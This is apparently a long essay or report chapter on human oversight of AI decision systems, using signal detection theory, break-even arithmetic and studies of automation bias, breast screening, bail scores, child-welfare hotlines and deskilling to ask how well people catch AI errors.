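The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, 16 per cent about −1 and 98 per cent about 2. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) uses these rates to compare two people in a memory test for faces. One recognises 84 per cent of the faces he has seen before and wrongly says he recognises 16 per cent of the new ones, so his d' is 1 − (−1) = 2. The other says yes more readily, with rates of 98 and 50 per cent, so her d' is 2 − 0 = 2. He gives the right answer 84 per cent of the time and she only 74 per cent, but on this measure they can tell old faces from new ones equally well.

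The hit rate, the share of wrong outputs an overseer rejects, is a poor measure of her ability when used alone. A caseworker who rejected every output would have a hit rate of 100 per cent even if she could not tell right outputs from wrong ones. A test of her performance therefore has to include both.

Problems with sensitivity and threshold also need different remedies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that successful monitoring requires the relevant information to be available and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. Showing the caseworker the date of the man's move could improve her sensitivity. Telling her to be more suspicious would probably only lower her threshold, and a target for the number of claims she closes each day would probably raise it.

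### When corrections add errors

Suppose the benefits office also has a system that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a claimant meets the medical conditions for sickness benefit. It gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. The caseworker reviews them all and reverses 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones.

| | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong answers | 20 stay wrong (misses) | 30 become right (hits) |
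| 950 right answers | 855 stay right | 95 become wrong (false alarms) |

The reviewer misses 20 of the office's 50 errors and introduces 95 new ones, so the office ends up with 115. Only 30 of her 125 rejections are justified. She distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than chance, with a d' of about 1.5, but right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many new errors.

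To find the point at which she breaks even, let p be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Averaged over all outputs, she removes pH errors per output and introduces (1 − p)F. If all errors are equally costly, her review breaks even when

pH = (1 − p)F

Here pH is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so F must be below 0.03 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2 per cent. She does more good than harm only if she rejects fewer than 30 of the 950 right answers. This limit gets stricter as the system improves. If only 10 answers in 1,000 were wrong and she still caught 60 per cent of them, her false-alarm rate would have to stay below about 0.6 per cent.

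She can't solve the problem just by becoming more reluctant to reject answers, because she would also catch fewer wrong ones. In the simplest version of the theory, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, lowering her false-alarm rate to 3.2 per cent would reduce her hit rate to about 37 per cent, and she would still add more errors than she removed. She would break even at a false-alarm rate of about 1.3 per cent, where she would catch only 24 per cent of the wrong answers. Even the best threshold for rejecting answers would only cut the errors from 50 to about 47. To do much better, she would need better information, more skill or a different set of cases to review.

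The same caseworker could correct many errors by using the fraud scores to choose which claims to review. If she reviews only the 120 claims with high scores, 80 of which belong to honest people, and her rates stay the same, she will clear 48 honest claimants and 4 fraudulent ones. Errors in this group fall from 80 to 36. Sterz and colleagues say this kind of preselection can help an overseer, and describe a hiring tool that filters out applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair. The drawback is that nobody would review the 10 fraudulent claims with low scores.

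Errors are rarely equally costly. Let a be the average harm that she prevents by correcting a wrong output, and b the average harm that she causes by reversing a right one. The break-even rule becomes

pHa = (1 − p)Fb

With the rates in the example, her review is worthwhile if a is more than 95 ÷ 30, or about 3.2, times as large as b. Suppose all 50 of the system's errors are refusals of people who are too sick to work, all 95 of hers are payments to people who don't qualify, and the city rates the harm of a wrongful refusal as 4 and of a wrongful payment as 1. Her review then reduces total harm from 200 to 175, even though it more than doubles the number of errors. If her false alarms were refusals instead, her review would greatly increase total harm.

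How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens next. In pill dispensing, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, a false alarm may cause only a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a dispensing error, so it makes sense for a system to flag possible errors readily. The city could make its own false alarms less harmful by having a colleague review each answer the caseworker rejects, instead of reversing it straight away. A false alarm would then take a few minutes of the colleague's time, provided the colleague could tell which rejections were justified.

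### Why unfairness is harder to detect

Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, but they point out that someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Whether the man in the example moved house, by contrast, is a question of fact. Suppose the city has two districts with 500 claimants each, and 40 of the 50 fraudulent claims come from the first district and 10 from the second. A perfect system flags exactly those 50, which means flagging 8 per cent of claimants in the first district and 2 per cent in the second. This is unfair if fairness means flagging both districts at the same rate, but fair if it means making mistakes at the same rate in both, since the system makes none. If the caseworker reports a problem, she scores a hit by the first standard and a false alarm by the second, so the city has to choose a standard before anyone can calculate her d'.

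Even with an agreed standard, a single case may contain no sign of unfairness. In the earlier hiring example, the system picked four of ten men and three of ten women. That gap of one person could easily be chance. At the same rates with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the gap would be 100 people, which almost certainly isn't chance. A rejected woman's file could look the same in both situations, so reading it more closely would not reveal the unfairness. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat fairness between groups as something to monitor across many decisions.

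An overseer who finds a pattern may still not know which decisions to change. Suppose the system checks equal numbers of honest immigrants and honest residents, and wrongly flags 60 immigrants and 40 residents. The caseworker can see that it flagged 20 more immigrants than residents, but she can't tell which 20 of the 60 to clear. She could clear 20 at random, which would make the totals equal but leave the cause in place. It would probably be better to change the system's data or threshold, or to stop using the system, but a caseworker rarely has the causal power to do any of these.

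Some unfairness is visible in a single case, for instance if changing only the nationality on a claimant's form lowers the score. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes software that monitors a system for possible unfairness. Its designers hope that the monitor will at least prompt the overseer to check an output she might otherwise have accepted, and that with experience she might learn to predict where the system will be unfair. The monitor will miss some unfair outputs and flag some fair ones. It also has to apply some standard of fairness, so an overseer who relies on it may overlook outputs that are unfair by a different standard.

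## How well do people catch the errors of AI systems?

In experiments, people miss many of an AI system's errors and also reject much of its good advice. To count these mistakes, researchers need to know the right answers, so they often write the advice themselves and plant errors in it. Planted errors are usually more frequent than real ones, though, and no patient or applicant suffers when a participant misses one. Evidence from real use is more mixed, and radiologists who screen for breast cancer have done well with AI.

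### When the advice is wrong

Doctors with training in AI can still follow its bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received a language model's ordinary suggestions on six written cases, while the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of them. Physicians in both groups could choose whether to consult the model, yet the group given the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it.

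An older experiment produced starker numbers. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

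| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The table compares results for right and wrong suggestions, so part of each gap probably reflects help from the right ones. It also doesn't show how often radiologists would err in a clinic, where a system would not normally be wrong in 12 cases out of 40 and a mistake would affect a patient.

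In a smaller experiment, experience seemed to protect people completely from the AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On the scans where the AI reported a false finding, the inexperienced readers found nothing abnormal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers found nothing abnormal in 19 of 30 either way. Thirty readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect on experts, and the mammography results suggest there is one.

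An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the comparison with unaided work suggests that the prompts made the readers worse on these cases. In the invented benefits office, the caseworker might likewise have noticed some of the 10 fraudulent claims with low scores if she had never seen the scores.

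In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert. If that result holds more widely, automation bias is partly the ordinary habit of deferring to an adviser.

### When people ignore the advice

Over-reliance is only half of the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair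 to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they chose had added well or repaid more.

Of the professionals, 460 chose without help. Another 474 received grades for each applicant from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

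Neither system influenced the professionals much. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, despite the warning. This bears on the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias, because being aware of a risk did not make these professionals treat the riskier system differently.

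The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who chose without help favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI favoured men and also disadvantaged Italian applicants. The professionals' own stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. A biased system therefore shifted the results towards its bias, even though the people using it mostly decided for themselves.

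People in this experiment rarely followed the AI's advice, whether or not the AI was fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one, which is easy to misread as meaning that they usually did what the AI recommended. An earlier notice from EU Policy Lab (2024) says that they "largely ignored AI advice".

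Choosing between strangers who have added up numbers is very different from hiring someone. The professionals also made the decisions themselves, with an AI as adviser, and nobody asked them to watch it for unfairness. Interviews with 13 of them suggest that a real workplace could be worse in one respect, because they saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

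Physicians may also ignore good advice from an AI system. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six difficult written cases and let a randomly chosen group use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent with conventional resources alone, while GPT-4 scored 92 per cent by itself. The trial was too small to exclude a modest benefit, and it didn't test why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked the model poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

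### What explanations add

A natural remedy is to explain why the system reached its output, so that people can judge when to trust it. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier et al., 2021) tested this on 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each chose antidepressants for 17 invented patients, 5 without a recommendation and 12 with one. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Some came with no explanation, and some with an empty one, which said only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnostic codes. Others came with a list of the features of the patient's history behind the recommendation, or with rules of thumb that experts use in prescribing.

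Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient as 0, 0.5 or 1. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.384 with a right one and 0.299 with a wrong one. Only the fall with wrong recommendations was statistically significant. There were two right recommendations for each wrong one, so the effects nearly cancelled out, and clinicians with recommendations averaged 0.356 overall. Always following the top recommendation would have scored 0.667.

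No type of explanation helped significantly. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw the list of features scored lowest, at 0.262, compared with 0.298 for those who saw no explanation. Jacobs and colleagues found that 0.262 was significantly below the score without a recommendation, but found no significant differences between the types of explanation. The experiment therefore shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, but does not establish whether some explanations made that advice more persuasive.

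Clinicians were about as confident after wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as without advice (3.67). Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning picked the recommended drug only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those with no familiarity. The clinicians who reported more familiarity also tended to choose worse drugs and to feel surer of their choices, although both associations were weak. Being sceptical of a system evidently doesn't ensure that people can tell when it is wrong.

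The patients were fictional, and the researchers recruited the clinicians through social media in 2019. They labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn how reliable any model was. A clinician who used one system for a year might do better. But the later evidence on explanations isn't much more encouraging. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and still made little use of the grades. Sánchez adds that the usual explanations are approximations made after the prediction, and that different methods can contradict each other about the same output.

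An explanation may also lack the fact a reviewer needs. The caseworker could learn that two addresses had raised the honest claimant's score and still not know that he had moved house.

### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Combining them tended to reduce performance where the AI was better alone and to improve it where the person was. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, as most overseers do.

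In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview that also draws on research from 2025, reaches much the same conclusion and gives an example that helps to explain it, in which an AI diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly and a doctor 80 per cent. If each diagnosis is a yes-or-no answer and the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 26 out of 100 patients. The AI will be right about 18 of these and the doctor about 8. A doctor who always deferred to the AI would be right 90 times, and one who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin would be right about 85 times. To do better than the AI, she has to overrule it correctly more often than she overrules it wrongly, even though all 26 cases looked to her like mistakes by the AI.

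She could be right up to 98 times if she always knew whom to believe, so there is a lot to gain in principle. People lose some of that gain by trusting the AI too little as well as too much. Gaube and colleagues state their finding in the title of their 2024 paper, *Underreliance harms human-AI collaboration more than overreliance in medical imaging*.

These averages cover very different tasks and mostly measure accuracy, so they are weak evidence about rare, serious harms or fairness. In the randomised medical trials Sánchez reviewed, AI helped doctors detect things in images but did not measurably help with open-ended diagnosis. In one colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used AI and 40.4 per cent when they did not. Sánchez selected the studies alone and did not aim for completeness,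 and the result on open-ended diagnosis comes from the single GPT-4 trial. The contrast still matters for oversight because it suggests that the type of task may affect the outcome more than the presence of a person does.

### Job centres, courts and child welfare

Poland's job centres are the standard example of oversight that was mostly nominal. From 2014, a computer program used an interview with each unemployed person to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help that person could receive. Staff could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Critics blamed lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the program was objective. The EDPS gives similar reasons why overseers in general are reluctant to override a system, including the worry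 that the system will prove right. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned the profiling the following year. Judging by the published figures, nobody established how many of the profiles were wrong.

American judges have been much more willing to override a system's recommendations. A 2011 Kentucky law required them to consider a score for the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another crime, and made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that releases increased only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges departed from the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for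 similar white defendants. These overrides added a disparity that the default alone would not have produced.

Judges in Kentucky may have had good reasons that the records don't contain, so a randomised trial is valuable. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly determined whether a judge saw the risk assessment. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing it did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that the tool's recommendations alone would generally have been less accurate than the judge's decisions. This is a counterexample to the idea that people only make AI decisions worse. But the result comes from one county, and accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

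The most encouraging field study of error detection comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a tool gives each report a risk score based on public records. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

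The fault created something close to a natural experiment, with real errors that nobody had planted. The experiment does not show that the staff made the right decisions about the children, because the corrected score is only an estimate of risk. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and the staff's decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. Albright found the reverse in Kentucky.

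Staff can use an AI system without noticing how often it fails. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), before anyone evaluated it independently. An independent study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see these alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge the model's performance across a whole hospital. A doctor could correctly reject every false alarm and still not realise how many patients with sepsis the model had failed to flag.

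### Success in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's screening programme. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening in which an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious findings on the image, as Lund University explains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of the mammograms needed only one reader.

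Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, including the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AusDoc's headline reported this as a 12 per cent cut, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, only that it was not worse by more than 20 per cent, the margin the researchers had chosen in advance. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of all cancers, 80.5 per cent compared with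 73.8, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers this unlikely to explain the result, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. Sánchez is more cautious, since the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. MASAI's results also don't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, because the trial compared two whole screening arrangements and had no group in which the AI worked alone.

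In a German screening study, AI caught errors made by radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. When radiologists chose to use the AI, they read the mammogram first. If they saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the image as highly suspicious, an alert appeared and they had to accept or reject it. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

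Radiologists also caught some cancers that the AI had missed, but with many false alarms. The AI tagged 154,891 mammograms in this group as normal. For 8,032 of them, at least one radiologist disagreed strongly enough to send the case to a conference with colleagues. The sites then recalled 1,905 of these women for more tests and found 20 cancers. That is one cancer for every 95 women recalled, compared with about one in seven for all recalls in the AI group. Whether finding these cancers justified the false alarms depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall, as in the break-even rule.

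Overall, after adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, with no increase in recalls. They calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, detection would still have been about 17 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 per cent lower. The study was not randomised, because radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI. Some members of the research team also worked for Vara, the company that makes it. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed don't appear in the detection figures.

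### What separated success from failure

How well people catch errors may depend partly on whether they had information that the system did not use. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could hear what the caller was alleging, which the tool's score did not take into account. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, by contrast, the researchers deliberately gave the AI only the characteristics that the professionals also saw, so a professional who disagreed with it had no extra facts to rely on.

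People probably also catch more errors when a system's output is easy to check. A radiologist can quickly look again at the region that the software has marked, but checking a suggested diagnosis for a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is one reason why AI helped in the detection trials but not in the GPT-4 trial, which did not test the idea. If so, the caseworker should catch more errors when she is given "these two addresses differ" than "this claimant is probably a fraud", because she can look up when the claimant moved.

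When radiologists see the AI's output may also matter, though the evidence is less consistent. The German radiologists formed their own view before any alert appeared. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score could send a case to a conference even if neither had selected it. That arrangement also did better than conventional reading. But the radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's marks as they read and still did well, so an independent first look can't be essential in every setting.

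The rule for settling disagreements between an AI and a human reader can matter as much as anyone's judgement. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, compared several ways of adding AI to a screening programme. Programmes that used it to sort mammograms by risk kept detection at about the same level and recalled 11 per cent fewer women. Where AI replaced one of the two readers, results ranged from a modest fall in recalls to a 90 per cent rise. The largest rises came from programmes that treated a case as suspicious if either the AI or the remaining radiologist flagged it.

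None of these factors has much direct support, because the studies differ in several ways at once, including in what they measured. The experiments with planted errors measured how people responded to those errors, while the screening studies counted cancers and recalls. A very good system could produce excellent screening results even if radiologists missed most of its few errors. MASAI's success is therefore good evidence for that arrangement, but weaker evidence that radiologists are good overseers.

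### What an override rate can show

A city can easily count how often a caseworker overrides an AI system, but that count doesn't show how well she catches the system's errors. Suppose two caseworkers each review the same 1,000 answers from a medical eligibility system, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50, a rate of 5 per cent. One rejects 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, which leaves 20 errors, counting the 10 she missed and the 10 she introduced. The other rejects 5 wrong answers and 45 right ones, which leaves 90.

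In the notation of signal detection, the override rate R is

R = pH + (1 − p)F

where p is again the share of outputs that are wrong, H the overseer's hit rate and F her false-alarm rate. A city that knows only R can't work out the other three. A low rate could mean that she never looks at the files, or that the system is nearly always right and she looks carefully every time. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, since the provider may have improved the system or the caseworker may have given up.

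A low override rate becomes informative once we know how often the system is wrong. An overseer can't correct more errors than she makes overrides, so H can be at most R ÷ p. Staff in Polish job centres changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. If 5 per cent of the profiles were wrong, they corrected at most 12 per cent of the errors, and their oversight was poor. If only 0.5 per cent were wrong, they could have corrected all of them. Given the pressures on the staff and how crude three categories are, the usual reading that they were rubber-stamping is probably right, but the 0.58 per cent figure doesn't prove it.

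Counts of overrides can also leave out some of the ways people change a system's output. A job-centre clerk who disliked a profile could, at least in principle, have changed how she entered an interview answer until the program gave the profile she wanted, and no record would show an override.

High override rates are no easier to interpret. They suggest independent judgement but don't show whether it was correct. The German radiologists rejected 52 per cent of the alerts they saw. Many of the rejected alerts were probably false, and dismissing them spared women unnecessary tests. Others may have been cancers, and their number can't be worked out from the figures on accepted alerts. Kentucky's judges overrode the default often enough to widen a racial gap, whereas overrides by Allegheny's staff narrowed one. If the city set its caseworker a minimum number of overrides, she could meet it by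 rejecting claims at random. To find out whether her overrides help, the city would have to establish the right answer for a sample of the outputs she accepted as well as those she rejected.

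## Does oversight assume that people can be replaced?

The radiologists in the breast-screening studies had learned to read mammograms without AI, and the caseworker in the invented benefits office had learned to judge claims by deciding them herself before the city bought its fraud-scoring system. Some critics argue that such skills fade once a machine does the work, so a law that requires people to check the machine relies on skills they are losing. This is a serious worry for some kinds of work, but the direct evidence is limited and the worry doesn't apply to every system.

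### The argument in steps

No single author seems to set out the whole argument. A reconstruction from several of them has five steps:

1. A machine takes over a task. The city's system sorts claims that the caseworker used to sort by reading files and telephoning claimants.
2. The person stays on to watch. She now checks the system's scores.
3. Lawmakers assume that she can still judge a claim as well as she did before.
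4. But her judgement came from doing the work. She decided hundreds of claims a month, found out how some of them ended, and discussed the strange ones with a colleague.
5. Without this practice her judgement declines, and her successors never acquire it. A watcher therefore can't restore what the city lost when it gave the task to the machine.

The city replaces a caseworker with a machine, then treats someone who watches the machine as a replacement for someone who does the work. A critic can accept that the machine sorts claims well and still object to the second replacement.

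Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) put the last two steps of the argument most bluntly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: "oversight degrades the overseer". They are discussing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and the users who have to approve the agents' actions. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, comes closest to the whole argument but has no data of its own. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may become less able to sense what a contract has left out.

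The fourth step depends on a view of judgement. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, draw on the historian Lorraine Daston, who connects discretion, including the ability to recognise exceptions, with experience. They add that people develop ethical judgement partly by listening to others and deliberating with them, and they object that policy treats oversight as a procedure. On this view, a caseworker alone with a screen and a checklist lacks both the practice and the colleagues that help people develop judgement.

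The third step is the easiest to dispute. The World Economic Forum piece claims that EU law largely assumes that the relationship between human competence and machine capability is stable. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also finds problematic assumptions about human judgement in the AI Act, though it still regards oversight as a necessary safeguard. But Article 26(2) requires the city to choose overseers with competence and training, so lawmakers evidently didn't assume that anyone could do the job. The gap is narrower than the critics suggest. The Act has no specific rule for maintaining overseers' competence once the job no longer gives them practice.

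### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry is much older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants that computers had begun to control. Designers often saw human operators as unreliable and automated as much as they could. The operators then had to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, which usually included watching the process and taking over when something went wrong.

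Operators need skill to take over a process, and watching it doesn't maintain that skill. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may be a beginner again after a long period of watching. He also has to take over when the process is behaving strangely, so he needs more skill than usual. Diagnosing a fault depends on knowledge that people build by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

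Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The problem is deeper if engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. It is then unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's answer when the operator and the computer disagree, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task "impossible".

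Only part of this applies to the benefits office. A plant operator may have to act within seconds, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. The caseworker usually has time to read the file. She can also telephone the claimant and get information the system doesn't have, so her task isn't impossible in Bainbridge's sense. But she still needs the long-term knowledge that comes from deciding claims and finding out what happened.

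### The substitution myth and the MABA-MABA trap

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the mistake behind the first replacement the "substitution myth". *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) describes it as the belief that a machine can take over a human task without fundamentally changing the rest of the system. Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized this belief in a 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* They objected to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA), which go back to the psychologist Paul Fitts. Designers used such lists to divide up work, as if moving one task to the machine would leave everything else unchanged.

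*The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) gives an early example from American railways. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers on freight cars to reduce accidents among railway workers. In 1894, one employee in 428 died and one in 33 was injured. After the railways complied, one in 357 died and one in 19 was injured. Jones attributes the increase to lawmakers automating a dangerous task without considering how workers dealt with the cars and with each other. But the figures are for railway employees in general, and traffic or reporting may also have changed, so they don't show that the couplers caused the increase. Accidents later fell, after Congress set standards for equipment and inspection and the railways started safety programmes.

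Lawmakers can make the opposite mistake by adding a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap". A policymaker sees that algorithms are bad at context and people are good at it, and concludes that combining them will give the strengths of both. But the combination can also have the weaknesses of both. The person may be too slow for the algorithm or too biased to preserve its consistency, and the algorithm may be too fast or too rigid for the person to consider the context. For example, the caseworker who cleared three times as many residents as immigrants undid the consistency of a system that had flagged equal numbers of each.

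Crootof and colleagues criticize regulators for adding a person without working out what that person is supposed to do or how the whole arrangement will work. They take no side on whether a person or an algorithm should make a given decision. They mention loss of skill ("skill fade") as one of several reasons the arrangement may work badly. The replacement argument is therefore narrower than the MABA-MABA trap, because a person can fail as an overseer on the first day, before losing any skill.

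### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists 12 assumptions about human oversight that it considers mistaken, and illustrates each with a case. Several of these cases, including Poland's job centres, Durham's HART tool and the radiologists misled by false suggestions, have already come up. Five others show how varied the failures are:

| Mistaken assumption | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
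| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon, a British symptom checker | It missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | The algorithm that adjusted English school grades in 2020 | An outside advisory group had no power to change it |
| Overseers will make up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology | Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge unsafe advice |
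| Overseers know what to do | A Basque tool that predicts violence by a partner | Judges and police often lacked the training to interpret its scores |
| Overseers have the right intentions | Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover benefits | Targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices, rather than their accuracy |

Few of these failures have much to do with lost skill. The staff who handled Robodebt notices understood enough to question them, according to the EDPS, but management wanted volume. A caseworker with 20 years of experience might have done no better under the same targets. The list is good evidence that lawmakers and organisations expect too much of overseers, but it supports the replacement argument only indirectly.

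The Watson case also illustrates the EDPS's warning that an organisation may test a system less thoroughly because it expects someone to catch the errors later. Oversight could then make a system more dangerous even if the overseer's skill never declined, because more errors would reach her.

### Evidence that skill declines

Using AI may undermine the expertise that people need to oversee it, which Gaube and colleagues call a central dilemma. They cite two studies of working professionals, one of which has become the standard example. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that had started using AI to point out polyps during colonoscopies. It compared only procedures that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the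 three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

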